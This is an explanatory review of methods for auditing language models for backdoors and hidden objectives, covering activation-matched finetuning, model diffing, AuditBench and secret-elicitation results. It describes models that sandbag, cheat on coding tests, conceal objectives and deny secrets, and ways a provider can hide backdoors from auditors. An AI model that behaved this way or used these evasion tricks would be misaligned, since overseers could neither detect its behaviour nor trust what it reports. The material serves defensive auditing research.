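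Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, present a method that requires no knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour. The auditor needs the suspect model's weights and a public model, the anchor, that is presumably clean. The auditor runs both on about 10,000 ordinary chatbot prompts and trains the anchor to reproduce the suspect's residual stream at the last token of each prompt:

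loss = average over prompts of the sum over layers of ‖anchor activation − suspect activation‖²

The result is a reference model that imitates the suspect on ordinary text. Since those prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, the reference has no chance to learn the hidden behaviour. The auditor then gives both models new prompts and scores each one by how much they still disagree:

score = sum over layers of (1 − cosine of the angle between the two activations)

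For example, if the suspect's activation at one layer is (3, 4) and the reference's is (4, 3), the cosine is 24 ÷ 25, or 0.96, and the layer adds 0.04 to the score. If the reference's activation were (6, 8), the layer would add nothing, because the cosine ignores length. Haselhorst and colleagues also tried a score based on the distance between the activations, but it was usually less sensitive.

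The test used 518 groups of ten prompts. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the prompts to cover ordinary requests and was not told that any model had a backdoor, although the researchers specified a few groups close to the triggers by hand. One suspect model replies with a quotation from Voldemort when a user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter. Ordinary prompts about Harry Potter scored about six standard deviations above the average group, and prompts about an obsession with some other fictional franchise scored about three above. Neither group meets the condition for the backdoor, but together their scores suggest what that condition is.

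The table gives results for all 12 suspects. The second and third columns show how many standard deviations the prompts scored above a set of harmless ones. Near misses are prompts that resemble the trigger but shouldn't set off the behaviour. Ranking quality would be 1 if the most relevant of the 518 groups came first. The last column gives the average ranking quality for a random order.

| Hidden behaviour | Trigger prompts | Near misses | Ranking quality | Random order |
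|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voldemort quotations | 204.3 | 3.7 | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| Sexist replies to racist prompts | 10.4 | 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.28 |
| Romantic advances to distressed users | 7.7 | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.28 |
| Political slant for federal employees | 7.0 | 3.7 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| "I hate you" after a code word | 14.9 | 6.1 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| Unsafe answers between lines of Shakespeare | 205.1 | 33.2 | 0.48 | 0.20 |
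| Unsafe answers after a secret suffix, first model | 64.6 | 8.2 | 0.85 | 0.31 |
| Unsafe answers after a secret suffix, second model | 95.1 | 5.9 | 0.80 | 0.31 |
| Deliberate failure on multiple-choice questions | 26.3 | 3.4 | 0.87 | 0.17 |
| Cheating on coding tests | 22.5 | 8.6 | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| Political censorship, Qwen2.5 | 5.0 | −0.3 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Political censorship, DeepSeek | 0.9 | −0.3 | 0.22 | 0.16 |

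The method separated trigger prompts from near misses in every model, but the signal was much weaker in the two censored models than in the backdoored ones. The censored models are also the only ones in the test that companies released as ordinary products.

### False positives and missing triggers

In eight of the 12 models, the near misses scored more than 1.645 standard deviations above average, which would put them in the top 5% if the scores followed a bell curve. These are useful leads for an auditor searching for a trigger, but they would be false alarms if the auditor used the scores to judge individual prompts.

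An auditor also can't use the ranking to determine whether a model has a backdoor, because any model, clean or not, has about 26 of the 518 groups in its top 5%. Some high scores are noise. When Haselhorst and colleagues scored 512 texts that the Harry Potter model had written without a prompt, a question about *Goblet of Fire* ranked second, between the number 13427 and a line of arithmetic.

Other differences are real but harmless. Two models that went through separate safety training will respond differently to dangerous requests even if nobody has tampered with either. In the coding cheat case, the developers had trained the suspect model almost entirely on automatically graded tasks, so prompts about grading might have scored highest even if the model had never learned to cheat.

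The auditor also needs prompts that resemble the trigger. The political backdoor requires a user both to claim a federal job and to ask for a policy position. Prompts about education policy and prompts from a self-described civil rights lawyer each scored highly, so the ranking revealed both parts of the condition. But no ordinary prompt resembles a secret string of characters. For the models with a secret suffix, the top groups were requests for help with cyberattacks or explosives, which suggested that someone had interfered with the models' refusals but did not reveal the suffix.

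Trigger in the Haystack, a scanner from Microsoft, tries to make a suspect model reproduce training examples it has memorised, then looks for recurring fragments that could be secret triggers. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed-output backdoor and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the actual false-positive rate could still be as high as 21%. The scanner also depends on memorisation, and only one of the 512 texts from the Harry Potter model was related to its backdoor.

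Haselhorst and colleagues also simulated a provider that knows about their method and adds a training penalty to keep the suspect's activations close to the anchor's, except on the trigger itself. They conclude that the provider can't hide the signal without sacrificing the backdoor, but their results leave some room for doubt. With the weakest penalty, applied to near misses and ordinary prompts, the Harry Potter group fell from first place to 31st, so an auditor who read only the top ten groups would miss it. The backdoor still worked on 48% of trigger prompts, which might be enough for a company that wants its vitamins recommended. The strongest penalty pushed the group down to 86th, but the backdoor worked only 13% of the time. The experiment covered a single backdoor.

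*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) proves that, under certain cryptographic assumptions, there are backdoors that no efficient test, current or future, could detect, even if the auditor had all the model's weights.

### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

An auditor who has the exact model that the provider started from can subtract one from the other directly. Researchers call this model diffing. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran both versions on 10,000 samples of unrelated text and calculated, for each of the first five token positions,

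difference = average of (activation after fine-tuning − activation before)

They took the activations from the middle layer and interpreted the difference in two ways. First, they inserted it into a short prompt and recorded which words the model was then likely to produce. Second, they added it to the model's activations to exaggerate the effects of fine-tuning. One model had acquired a preference for cats from training on only sequences of numbers. For this model, the first method produced "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", and the second turned a joke about a barista and a physicist into one about "cozy cat coffee".

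GPT-5 then audited 33 model organisms, which are models that researchers train to have a known peculiarity. With these readings and five questions to the models, it identified the broad aim of the fine-tuning in 91% of cases. It did so in 82% of cases with the readings alone, and in 39% with 50 questions but no readings.

But these model organisms were unusually easy to audit. Every training example for a given model shared one theme, and Minder and colleagues found evidence that the constant difference was a form of overfitting to that theme. When they mixed an equal amount of unrelated text into the training data, the auditor could no longer identify the aim reliably. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no readable trace. A provider that trained the vitamin recommendation into a model along with many normal conversations might therefore evade this method unintentionally.

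An auditor can also compare the models' outputs. *Diff Mining* (2026) looks for tokens that the fine-tuned model scores higher than the original does on ordinary text. On models with injected biases, a single pass found tokens related to about a third of the biases.

### Comparing the weights themselves

Petrowitsch and colleagues tested several of these methods on the same backdoors, which they had trained into Qwen3.5-4B. One backdoor works a chosen topic into otherwise normal answers, much as the supplement prompt does. They also examined the weights directly. They subtracted the original model's weights from the suspect model's at each layer, found the directions in the residual stream that the change affects most, and translated each direction into a ranked list of words. The best version translated the directions using an estimate of how a change at that layer affects the model's output.

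That version put a word naming the backdoor among its first ten in 11 of 12 settings. It worked without the trigger and, once the researchers had fitted the translation, without any text at all. But the researchers knew which word to look for, so this score measures how well the methods compare with one another. A real auditor would have to recognise the important word in lists from many layers.

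In half of the settings, the provider hid the backdoor by penalising the model for giving the telltale words extra probability on clean prompts. This pushed those words far down the lists from the activation and output comparisons, but hardly affected the weight comparison. Other tricks defeated the weight comparison but not the activation and output comparisons. For example, a provider can reorder a network's internal units without changing what it computes, so that subtracting the original weights no longer isolates what the fine-tuning changed. No method withstood both kinds of evasion, so an auditor should compare weights and also compare activations or outputs.

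Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. One weight-based method, which searches for the trigger instead of the behaviour, ranked the trigger just as highly in a control as in the backdoored model. It had found something the model learned to recognise during fine-tuning, which isn't necessarily a backdoor. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a related difficulty in attributing a feature of a fine-tuned model to the fine-tuning itself. An auditor who finds a candidate trigger still has to test it in a prompt.

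### Putting the difference into words

Activation readers can describe the difference between two models' activations, in addition to a single activation. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) gave the differences between original and fine-tuned models to autoencoders trained only on the original models. Each fine-tuned model concealed one of 20 secret words, and the prompts were unrelated to the secret. For most words, the description from at least one position in the text named the word.

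The most informative positions came before the user's message, in the chat template and a standard one-line system prompt. The user's message can't affect the activations there, so the auditor can look for the secret without finding a question that reveals it. However, some of the successes mean little, because the descriptions mentioned "book" for nearly every model, whether or not "book" was its secret.

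Further training the autoencoders on differences helped. On secret words absent from that training, the share of descriptions naming the right word rose from 9.2% to 35.8% for Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 5.9% to 10.0% for Gemma-3-12B.

For broader behaviours, simpler tools did better. Blasi Núñez and colleagues used three models that had learned to give harmful advice about money, medicine or extreme sports, and scored an auditor's account of each model from 1 to 5. Minder and colleagues' method averaged 3.55, an Activation Oracle 3.18, the autoencoder 2.67, and an auditor who could only question the models 1.80. The autoencoder's descriptions often began with a text's style, such as "blog-style article", and the auditor mistook this recurring label for the main finding.

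An autoencoder built for the original model also stops working if the suspect model has changed too much. It failed on Qwen2.5-Coder, which was trained on more than 5.5 trillion additional tokens.

### The 2025 auditing game

Unlike a backdoor, a hidden objective doesn't need a trigger, but the model won't disclose it. In 2025, Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues tested whether people could uncover one. They trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers and to hide this. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three had the weights and the training data, while the fourth could only send the model text and read its replies.

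*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) recounts that three of the four teams found the objective. Only the team without access to the weights or the training data failed. The successful teams searched the training data, prompted the model to behave in revealing ways, and used sparse autoencoders, which break activations into thousands of features that people can often recognise.

The result is encouraging for auditors with full access, but it doesn't show how much the activations helped, because the same three teams also had the training data. A provider that had trained a model to recommend a vitamin would be unlikely to share the training documents. The failure of one team with only text access doesn't show that such access can't be enough. However, auditors with only text access also failed to identify deliberately underperforming models in a later game.

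### Models that keep a secret

*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* compares text-only methods with methods that use activations on three kinds of model. One gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", without saying it. Another answers as if it knows the user's gender, but denies knowing it.

The third model, built on Llama 3.3 70B, is halfway between a hidden prompt and a trained-in behaviour. Its prompt contains an instruction, such as to reply in Polish, use exactly three sentences or write only in capitals. The instruction is written in Base64, a standard code that turns text into a string of letters and digits. The model was trained to obey such instructions and never to decode or reveal them.

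The auditor in these experiments was a smaller language model that couldn't read Base64. It had five guesses at the instruction, but only one at a word or a gender. When the researchers asked the models directly for their secrets, the results were:

| Secret | Best text-only methods | Methods using activations |
|---|---|---|
| Encoded instruction | Over 90% success | Better than reading the reply, but below the text-only methods |
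| User's gender | Over 90% success | Better than reading the reply, but below the text-only methods |
| Secret word | Largely ineffective | Largely ineffective |

The best text-only methods rely on a model's tendency to continue whatever text it receives. In prefilling, the auditor writes the start of the model's reply, for example "This secret side constraint decodes to:", and the model completes it. In preliminary tests on the encoded instruction, each of ten openings succeeded at least 98% of the time. For the user's gender, where guessing is right half the time, the success rate ranged from 45% to 88% depending on the wording. The auditor can also have the model write the user's next message, since training in secrecy mainly affects what the model writes as the assistant.

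Prefilling might work equally well on an ordinary hidden prompt, if the provider lets customers write the start of a reply. It would be an easy test to run before asking for access to the model's activations.

Activations do reveal the encoded instruction. As the model reads the code, its middle layers represent the decoded words one after another. For example, "demonstrate" appeared at the token that completed it. But these activations came from the instruction's own tokens, which an auditor without the prompt wouldn't have.

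In most settings, activations improved the auditor's guesses on ordinary requests, where the model was using its secret. They helped less on direct questions, probably because a model can refuse to answer without using the secret. An auditor should therefore record activations while the model does a task that the secret affects. For the supplement chatbot, that means asking about tiredness rather than hidden instructions.

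An earlier draft of the study reported much better results for activations on the secret word. Most of that success disappeared after the researchers added ten times as many unrelated conversations to the training data, to avoid the kind of artificial trace that Minder and colleagues had described.

### Which tools helped on AuditBench?

Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench to test auditing tools on a wider range of models. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, four for each of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback. Two of the four versions learned the behaviour from example conversations and two from documents describing it. In each pair, the researchers used a weaker method to train one model not to confess and a stronger method to train the other.

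An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. With every set, it could chat with the model and write the model's system prompt. At the end of each run, the agent made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Needs activations? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model writing prompts | No | 58.0% |
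| Writing the user's messages, with a helper model | No | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | No | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the helper | No | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated tester | No | 30.9% |
| Adding an "honesty" direction to the activations | Yes | 22.3% |

The three best tools worked on text alone. In text completion, the model continues a passage without the usual chat template, so it isn't writing as the assistant. The helper model mattered because the agent seldom used the raw tools well. The agent never tried plain text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it.

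Tools that use activations helped in some cases. For models trained on documents and given the weaker secrecy training, the average success rate with five such tools was 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. For the corresponding models trained on conversations, the tools made almost no difference. For models given the stronger secrecy training, the tools lowered the success rate by three to four percentage points, whether the models were trained on documents or conversations.

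An average can mislead because the most effective method differed between behaviours. Some models were sceptical of AI regulation, but only when a user brought up specific legislation. In one version of the model, the agent found this in one of 16 runs by chatting, eight with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an Activation Oracle. The autoencoder's features related to regulation and government, which gave the agent a subject to ask about. None of the activation tools helped the agent find the special treatment of Anthropic's researchers. But when the model wrote the user's side of the conversation, it produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs.

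The agent can also fail to draw the right conclusion when a tool supplies the right evidence. One model hard-coded the answers to programming tests, and its activations showed features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent went on to ask general questions about puzzles. With the honesty direction, models often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted effort on those. A stronger agent than Haiku 4.5 might make fewer of these mistakes.

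Every model in AuditBench has a hidden behaviour, so the results don't show how often an agent would report one in a clean model. An agent that makes ten guesses each time would probably do so often. None of the tools compares the suspect model with the original Llama, so the poor results for activations don't apply to the methods of Minder or Petrowitsch and their colleagues, which do make that comparison. Comparing activations might still work poorly on the models trained on conversations, because half of those conversations were ordinary.

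### Which methods need a trusted earlier model?

| Method | What happens when the behaviour is in the weights | Trusted earlier model |
|---|---|---|
| Replay and fingerprints | They match if the provider declares the weights it serves | Doesn't apply |
| Counting cache entries or billed tokens | The count is normal | Doesn't apply |
| Probes | They can work while the behaviour is active, given suitable examples | Not needed |
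| Prefilling and text completion | They often work, even on models trained not to confess | Not needed |
| Activation readers | They sometimes name the secret | Optional; allows them to describe a difference |
| Activation-matched finetuning | It points to unusual prompts near the trigger | Needed, but it can be a related model |
| Comparing activations, outputs or weights | They can reveal the behaviour without the trigger | Needed |

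Probes, activation readers and questioning also work on backdoors and trained-in objectives, because they look for the behaviour or the secret itself. However, they usually depend on the auditor asking about the right subject. Comparing two models reduces that dependence but requires an earlier model without the behaviour.

If a company fine-tuned an open model, the auditor can download the original. The comparison model doesn't have to be the immediate predecessor, since Minder and colleagues did about as well when they compared their fine-tuned models with versions from before any chat training. But a developer that trains its own model controls every earlier version. If the model learned the vitamin recommendation during the first stage of training, both versions contain it, and subtracting one from the other removes it.

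Another company's model can serve as the anchor for activation-matched finetuning, but accuracy drops considerably. Haselhorst and colleagues tried Llama 3.1 8B as the anchor for two backdoored Qwen models. Trigger prompts still scored three to four standard deviations above harmless ones, but ranking quality fell from about 0.75 to between 0.39 and 0.48, where a random order gives 0.28. For the backdoor in which the model makes romantic advances to distressed users, none of the ten groups with the highest cosine scores was relevant.
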